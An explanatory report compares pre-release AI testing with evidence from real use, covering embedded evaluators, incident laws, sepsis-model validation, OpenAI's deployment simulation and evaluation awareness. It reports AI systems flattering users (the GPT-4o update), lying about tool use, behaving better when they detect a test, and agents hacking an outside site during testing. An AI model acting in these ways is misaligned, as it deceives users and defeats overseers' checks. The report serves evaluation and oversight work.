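Data donation, as in the studies of ChatGPT and Character.AI chats, lets researchers collect conversations with almost no involvement from the company and ask donors about outcomes at the same time. But donors are a biased sample, and employees usually have no right to donate conversations that belong to their employer. The method is therefore better suited to studying companionship or homework than AI at work.

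Researchers who test a system from outside need protection from the company. Under a legal *safe harbour*, a company promises not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they act in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as reporting a flaw privately first. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports on a workshop where many speakers wanted such protection for AI, which lagged behind software security in offering it. A safe harbour would help researchers find faults, but they would still need the company's logs to learn how often ordinary users encounter them.

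### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge. Later that month, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. The accord didn't specify how these reviews should work.

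The old disagreement about trade secrets soon complicated the promises. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR access like an employee's. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

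| Level | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | A narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More internal information | Their findings, with redactions that they can publicly challenge |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what an employee can | Similar to the second level |

Three weeks later, the arrangement produced its first results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help rival developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the hidden evidence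 had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement where other experts might have disagreed.

The access did let METR disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

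On November 16, OpenAI announced its own arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert human control.

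Apollo's terms set detailed limits on what it can publish. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the choice of evaluators, but argues that the arrangements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

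Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, objecting that OpenAI often approves the members of the evaluation teams and chooses which of its staff they can speak to. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.) Choosing the interviewees could create its own selection bias if evaluators never meet the employees with the most serious concerns. An evaluator that can explain the limits of its assessment, as Apollo can, makes this bias easier to notice but still lacks those interviews.

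Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that evaluators' access produces useful results. They also need complete records, enough time and a fair comparison. For example, after OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research went to OpenAI to find out what had happened. Reuters reports that they had planned to spend two days there but needed six days over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their findings on an incomplete record.

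According to Mother Jones, the researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Evaluators that depend on companies' invitations also have a reason to be tactful, even when nobody can censor them. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but they said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced their drafting and redactions.

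The more basic limit on judging AI by its outcomes is what these evaluators study. Anthropic doesn't give even METR access to customer data, and the first assessments at OpenAI concentrate on training and internal use. Such evaluations may show whether AI speeds up an AI company's research, which is an outcome, but they won't show whether patients or borrowers are better off. It is reasonable to keep evaluators away from customers' conversations, but an evaluator could still check a denominator without reading any of them, by inspecting the code that determines which conversations the company counts.

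### What the law requires in December 2026

Two duties in the EU's AI Act directly concern what happens after release. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The organisations that use the system can supply these data. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. Neither duty has much practical effect yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

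Separate rules already require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A code of practice for these developers also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice, and that evaluators often get too little access, information and time to be rigorous.

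Two American states have passed reporting laws for developers of advanced models:

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems, such as deaths | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread or disruptive | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
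| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents with frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The state laws are mainly about catastrophes and loss of control, so they will miss most of the ordinary harm a chatbot might do, such as giving bad advice about medication. California keeps individual reports out of its public records and plans to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. None of the three laws requires a company to publish usage figures alongside the incidents, so the laws won't produce a rate of harm that outsiders can check.

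The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to a right of access for researchers. Under Article 40, researchers can request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, such as risks to public health or elections. A national regulator vets the researchers and their project. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would reveal trade secrets or weaken security.

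Whether this right covers chatbots depends on how the European Commission classifies them. It applies only to services that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A chatbot that searches the web could count as a search engine, and one that is part of a designated platform might come under that platform's duties. But it's less clear that researchers could then demand conversations that involve no searching. Designated services must also protect their users' privacy, so even a successful request might give researchers only summaries or access in a secure research room.

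Governments can also get data through contracts, because they buy AI systems. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing American law on procurement and performance measurement already gives agencies the authority and the mandate to evaluate AI continuously. On that view, an agency could make usage and outcome records a condition of purchase without a new law.

### The FDA and ECRI

American hospitals may get a shared system for tracking AI devices. On November 18, 2026, Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, said that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to measure how these devices perform over time where clinicians use them. ECRI is looking for hospitals to help build the system, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Schabacker gave no timetable or contract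 value and named no participating hospitals.

ECRI has also extended its network for reporting problems with medical devices to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports. The two projects could complement each other, since clinicians' reports can reveal unexpected failures, while regular measurement across hospitals could catch a gradual decline in performance that no single clinician would notice. Regular measurement could also show how many patients staff used the device on, and make hospitals less dependent on the manufacturer.

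The hospitals that volunteer may not be typical, because those with good data systems and spare staff are more likely to join. They may also be better at catching a device's mistakes. If so, the results would make a device look safer than it is in a small hospital without those resources. Schabacker advised hospitals to ask who else uses a device and whether those settings are similar to their own.

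He also doubted that having a clinician check the AI's work offers much protection by itself. A hospital can require a doctor to look at every X-ray that an AI has interpreted, but the doctor's check may be only a brief glance, and the hospital would have to audit a sample of these checks to learn how often doctors catch serious errors. The manufacturer can't do this audit because the records of what the doctors did belong to the hospital.

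## How well do tests before release predict what happens after it?

A hospital about to buy an AI tool has no outcome records for it yet, so the hospital has to treat the developer's test results as a forecast. Researchers can check that forecast if someone measured the same system before and after its release. Few such comparisons exist, and the two measurements are often of different things.

### The Epic sepsis model

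Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes record software for American hospitals, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had developed it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5.

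Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of only 0.63. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 843 of the stays with alerts, about one in eight, involved sepsis. Many of those patients were already being treated, and only 183 hadn't received antibiotics in time.

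Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic and the Michigan team had defined sepsis differently. Epic hadn't miscalculated. It used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and counted it as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and ignored any score the model produced after a clinician had stepped in. Under Epic's definition, a model can do well by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis, which doesn't help them.

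Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would reduce false alarms. It would, but it would also miss more cases, and the AUROC would still be 0.63 because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined outside studies of this and other Epic tools:

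| What the tool predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Death, for planning end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Epic's figure for deterioration was almost exactly right. The large gap for the end-of-life tool may partly reflect which patients the outside researchers studied. Two of the three studies covered only cancer patients and found 0.71 and 0.73, while the third covered older adults in general and found 0.82.

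Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time Epic's tests were a good guide to accuracy. The new model also beat the old one at every site.

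They were less useful for predicting what staff would experience. When the researchers set the model to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis. The threshold score needed to catch that many ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital can't simply copy another's. The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, who made up 30% of all sepsis patients at Michigan.

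The alerts were live during the study, so they could have prompted doctors to order antibiotics and cultures, and the researchers used those orders to identify sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates didn't change after the hospitals switched models, which suggests the effect was small. The study wasn't designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

### Medical advice with and without people

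A chatbot's usefulness also depends on what people tell it and what they do with its answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The task was to name the possible causes and choose one of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

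The researchers gave the scenarios directly to the language models GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They also recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use either one of these models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a health website.

On their own, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, and people without the models had 76% higher odds of naming one. People using the models chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than people without them.

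The transcripts show where the information got lost:

| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model reads the whole scenario | 91% to 99% |
| Model talks with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant gives a final answer | Less than 34.5% |

Some people left out important symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The person added more later in only 7 of those. The models also made it hard to recognise a good answer. They suggested an average of about two conditions per conversation, and only a third of these were right. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

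Exam questions and simulated patients, two common kinds of test, would both have missed the problem. On exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% where people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but the scenarios they did well on weren't the ones real people did well on. Their answers also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or none did.

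The participants earned £2.25 each and were reading about an illness they did not have. A sick person might describe their symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The study also measured people's decisions, which are only a proxy for their health. It is strong evidence that testing a model alone can greatly overstate how much it helps people, but the overstatement may be larger or smaller for patients using current models.

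### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Testing with real users doesn't help if the developer measures the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence it had before the launch:

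| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) | None |

OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

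OpenAI had also used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. It used the same kind of rating as one of its measures in the A/B test. That made the test a weak check, because a model that has learned to please people will tend to get good ratings whether or not it helps them. Users can also be mistaken about whether AI helped, as the developers in METR's study were. And they rate an answer straight away, while the results of bad advice may take weeks to appear. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

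After the launch, OpenAI saw within about two days of monitoring that something was wrong. The episode shows that the tests failed to predict the model's behaviour, but OpenAI reported no figures on how many people had acted on the model's encouragement or come to harm, so we can't tell from it how that behaviour affected people. OpenAI now says it will test for sycophancy before a release and can block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

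### How deployment simulation works

Ordinary safety tests aren't designed to predict how often a model will misbehave. Developers write the prompts themselves or choose ones that have caused trouble before, so a failure rate of 10% on the test could mean one failure in a thousand real conversations or one in a million. *Deployment simulation* uses a representative sample of real conversations instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers describe how it works:

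1. They pick users' messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after software has removed identifying details. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers write instructions for another model, the grader, to identify each kind of misbehaviour, and then freeze them. The share of simulated replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
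5. After the release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

They tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, help with violence, invented facts and lies about using a tool. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, but analysed the earlier releases in hindsight.

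### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One came from Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made up of real prompts that had previously led to misbehaviour. The other assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one.

The first check was whether each method correctly predicted if a behaviour would become more or less common. Among behaviours whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Challenging Prompts covers only nine kinds of prohibited content, and for these the simulation was right 92% of the time and Challenging Prompts 54%.

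Those percentages represent 12 and 7 cases out of 13. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremist content, where the test found no failures in either the old or the new model and so predicted no change. Excluding extremist content, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Also, nobody knows before a release which rates will change 1.5-fold. Across changes of all sizes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. The simulation still did better, but its lead was much smaller than in the headline figures.

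Most forecasts were within 2 to 5 times the real rate. If the forecast is 20 cases per 100,000 replies, an error of up to fivefold means that the real rate could be anywhere from 4 to 100. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4:

| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 replies) | Previous model | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
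| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator and falsely presents this as a search. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low.

Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming no change (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. It helped most when there was a change to predict, as it was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate had changed at least 1.5-fold and 3 of the other 9.

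The overall result also depends on how the researchers scored the forecasts:

**Score = −[*K* × log(*p*) + (*N* − *K*) × log(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N***

Here *p* is the forecast rate, *N* is the number of replies checked and *K* is the number the grader flagged. A lower score means the real count was less surprising given the forecast. Errors on common behaviours tend to raise the score more. The simulation would have had the better average score if invented facts, which it forecast badly, were left out. The researchers first recorded the previous model's rate for invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look slightly better than assuming no change. They corrected the mistake, although this made their method look worse.

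OpenAI registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts in the table on April 20, 2026, after the model's release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. It had registered an earlier set on March 6, before the release, and then made the simulation more realistic. The March forecasts weren't significantly better than either of the simpler methods. The April ones were somewhat better than Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers fixed an error in that comparison after seeing the results, so they don't treat it as confirmation.

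### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people start different kinds of conversation after the release, or because the simulation doesn't behave like the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversation openings from its own release. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

**Forecast ÷ real rate = (rate with old openings ÷ rate with new openings) × (rate with new openings ÷ real rate)**

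Suppose the simulation finds 10 cases per 100,000 replies with the old openings and 20 with the new ones, while the real rate is 60. The forecast from the old openings is six times too low. Changes in people's conversations account for a factor of 2, and differences between the simulation and the product account for a factor of 3. In other cases, the two errors can cancel out, which makes the method look more accurate than it is.

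For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, and say they have since fixed the problem.

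Tools are harder to simulate. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the researchers want to forecast. They therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. This simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one, it was wrong 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing. When the simulator lacked those aids, the judging model was wrong only 11.6% of the time.

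Even a perfect simulation could mispredict how often a model shows a behaviour after release, because that rate changes over time. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more during one model's release than between one model and the next. OpenAI adjusts its products after launch, for example by changing the standing instructions it gives the model, so some of the gap between a forecast and the real rate may come from these changes rather than from the test. The researchers think that using only the most recent conversations would help.

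### What the forecasts leave out

The study covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and other companies' applications built on OpenAI's models. People may well use temporary chats for the subjects where a bad answer would do the most harm. The researchers checked their forecasts against conversations selected in the same way, so a close match doesn't show that the forecasts hold for anyone else.

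Tests before release are also likely to miss rare failures. The GPT-5.4 check covered about 700,000 conversations, enough to find a new kind of misbehaviour reliably only if it occurs at least once in 35,000 replies. That figure depends on the audit noticing anything that appears ten times. The only evidence that it would is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1 and which the audit would have caught before that release. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

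The forecasts also cover only outputs graded by another model, not what happened to people. Using the same grader before and after release can hide its mistakes. If it misses half of all invented facts in both sets of replies, the forecast can look perfect even though both rates are half what they should be. Even a perfect count of replies that encourage emotional dependence wouldn't show how many people became dependent. Encouraging dependence is one of the behaviours on the list closest to what went wrong with GPT-4o, and its real rate was three times the forecast.

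All the authors work for OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that it can predict its models' behaviour. They published results that count against their method, but outsiders can't repeat the main analysis without access to private ChatGPT conversations.

Outsiders could do something similar with WildChat's public conversations. The researchers regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of them with each of three models. The resulting predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would behave better were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so WildChat is a poor basis for choosing between two similar models.

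Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which helps the grader detect deception. Without that reasoning, the average error for behaviours such as lying about tools rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could be due to chance.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a test misleading if the model then behaves better than usual. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations when it thinks they are real and 0.1% when it thinks they are a test. If it recognises 99% of test conversations, its rate of misbehaviour in the test will be about 0.11%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate in real conversations will be about 0.96%, nearly nine times as high.

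OpenAI's researchers measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, and had monitors read GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that it thought it was in a test or was considering how someone would check its work:

| Measure | Real use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy says it is a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (tests for scheming and cheating) |
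| Reasoning considers how someone will check the work | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The separate copy recognised traditional tests mainly by obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real use for a test, it was mostly because people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

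These results are good evidence that tests built from real conversations are harder to recognise as tests than artificial ones. They are weaker evidence that the model behaves naturally in the simulation. The separate copy's answers show that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, but they don't show that it usually considers whether it is being tested. Reading the model's reasoning can also miss awareness that isn't written there. The comparison used conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun, but a new model would be continuing an older model's conversation and might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

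In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Deployment simulation can reveal little about that danger, because people rarely ask for help with a biological weapon in an ordinary chat. OpenAI's researchers say that such risks need other kinds of test. But tests built to draw out a dangerous capability are often the easiest for a model to distinguish from real use. Waiting for evidence from real use is also risky. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious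 harm.

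## What can each kind of evidence establish that the other cannot?

Hospitals and companies face the same dilemma as governments when they decide whether to act on test results or wait for outcomes. Each kind of evidence has different strengths:

| What the decision-maker needs | Pre-deployment testing | Outcome evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time of arrival | Before anyone relies on the system | Days to years after release |
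| Control over conditions | High, with the same questions for every model | Low, unless someone randomises who gets the AI |
| Realism | Only as good as the testers' picture of real use | High for the people and places in the records |
| Coverage of rare harm | Testers can provoke a rare failure but not learn how often it will happen | Records can show how often it happens, but only after very heavy use |
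| Cost | Mainly computing and experts' time; cheap to repeat | Follow-up and linkage, often for thousands of people |
| Who bears the risk | Mainly the developer and testers | Users and bystanders |
| Ease of checking by outsiders | Anyone with access to the model can rerun a public test | Usually impossible without the owner's records |

The division of risk isn't absolute, because AI systems can have real outcomes before public release. In 2026, several laboratories' AI agents affected outside systems during testing. Companies also often use their most advanced systems internally first, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out.

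The two kinds of evidence also overlap. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes evaluation before and after release as a continuum. An A/B test, for example, gives a company evidence from real users before most people have the new version.

### The case for outcome evidence

Hospitals buy AI tools to improve patients' health, and only patient outcomes can show whether the tools do that. Schwartz and colleagues match each method to the questions it can answer. A benchmark can measure how often a system gives the most accurate answer, but finding out whether AI assistants improve the quality of work requires studying people who use them. The study of medical advice supports this, since models that did well alone did poorly when people used them.

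Outcomes can also reveal uses that nobody tested for. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016. Within a day, Twitter users had taught it to post racist messages. Rao and colleagues argue that controlled tests can't account for the variety of real interactions, and that findings from real use should be used to update the tests.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. The report cites this as evidence that some harms appear only after release. But the researchers found the problem by experiment, so a developer could have found it before release with a better test.

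A serious objection is that even complete outcome data can leave a dispute unresolved. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the argument over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the score wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk in both groups. Both can be true, as these invented figures show:

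| | Group A (1,000 people) | Group B (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 500, of whom 300 reoffend (60%) | 200, of whom 120 reoffend (60%) |
| Rated low-risk | 500, of whom 100 reoffend (20%) | 800, of whom 160 reoffend (20%) |
| People who don't reoffend but were rated high-risk | 200 of 600 (33%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |

A high rating means a 60% risk of reoffending in both groups, but people in group A who don't reoffend are three times as likely to be rated high as those in the other group. More data wouldn't settle which comparison matters, so someone has to decide, preferably before seeing the results.

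Outcome evidence also tends to reveal faults when they are hardest to fix. Vadlamani and colleagues note that developers have to correct a released model quickly, which rules out retraining it from scratch. By the time a fault is found, many other companies may have built products on the model, and those products can share the fault.

### The case for testing before release

Testing can prevent harm that outcome data would record only after it happened. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a potentially high-risk model. If the results were unsatisfactory, regulators could require more safeguards or further training. Evaluators could also test the model during training to find threats earlier.

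For some dangers, testing is the only acceptable source of evidence. Nobody should find out whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon by releasing it and seeing whether attacks follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in 2025 several developers reported that new models had triggered early warnings or that they couldn't rule out dangerous capabilities, and strengthened their safeguards as a precaution. Outcome data would have come too late to justify that step. But nobody knows whether the safeguards prevented an attack, because we can't observe what would have happened without them.

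Tests can also be repeated. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 40 of 1,000 test runs, and in 2 of 1,000 after the developer changes its instructions. If nothing else changed, the new instructions almost certainly explain the improvement. If complaints fall after a similar fix to a released product, the cause could also be a change in who uses it or what they ask.

Supporters of testing can respond to its well-known failures by proposing better tests. *RISED* (2026) treats Epic's sepsis model as the classic case of real-world failures that a pre-release evaluation missed. It proposes a broader evaluation that checks, for example, whether a model's predictions match an independent measure of patients' needs.

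The best objection to tests is that they lose value once developers and models adapt to them. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, compare this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. With AI models, this may happen without anyone intending to cheat, because training can reward whatever does well on the test. Harder tests help for a while, but Gasser and colleagues expect them to lose value too, and suggest giving every major evaluation framework an expiry date.

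They say the same of monitoring after release, so their argument isn't simply a reason to prefer outcomes. A company can raise its chatbot's thumbs-up rate by making it flatter people, as the GPT-4o update suggests. It's much harder to lower a death count without making anyone safer, although a company could still fail to report some deaths.

### Results that arrive after the model has gone

Researchers who measure a slow outcome may get their result after the system has been retired. Epoch AI tracks which model leads its Capabilities Index, a score based on more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about seven times while researchers waited for a one-year outcome.

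A model can stay in use after another overtakes it, and Epoch AI counts even gains that are smaller than the margin of error. A company's release dates are a better guide to what its customers experience. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 between August 2025 and April 2026. A clinic that always switched to the newest of these would have used five models in under nine months.

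Suppose a trial takes six months to recruit patients, follows them for a year and needs three months for analysis. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise by about 25 points during the 21-month trial, which is more than the gap of about 21 points between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5. Evaluators can shorten the wait by choosing an outcome that appears sooner, as in the Nairobi trial, which used a 14-day window.

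### When a result carries over to the next model

An old result can still be useful if something other than the model limited the outcome. In the Nairobi trial, clinical officers fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of the red alerts that physicians reviewed. If that's why patients did no better, a more accurate model might also make little difference, but if the model's mistakes were the reason, its successor could do much better. A trial that records what people did with the advice makes it easier to tell which explanation is right.

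Evidence that a model helps on average probably carries over to its successors more safely than evidence that it does no harm. Successors usually keep most of the earlier model's abilities, but they can acquire new faults, as GPT-5.1 did when it began passing off calculations as web searches. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that even small changes to an application can alter its behaviour unpredictably and override safety features.

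Evaluators can check how much the failure rate could change by running the successor on the old model's saved cases. Suppose the old model advised on 10,000 patients, and treatment failed for 200 of them (2%). The successor gives the same advice for 9,700 patients, including 180 of those whose treatment failed, and different advice for the other 300. If the same advice leads to the same result, the successor would have between 180 failures (1.8%), if treatment works for all 300, and 480 failures (4.8%), if it works for none of them.

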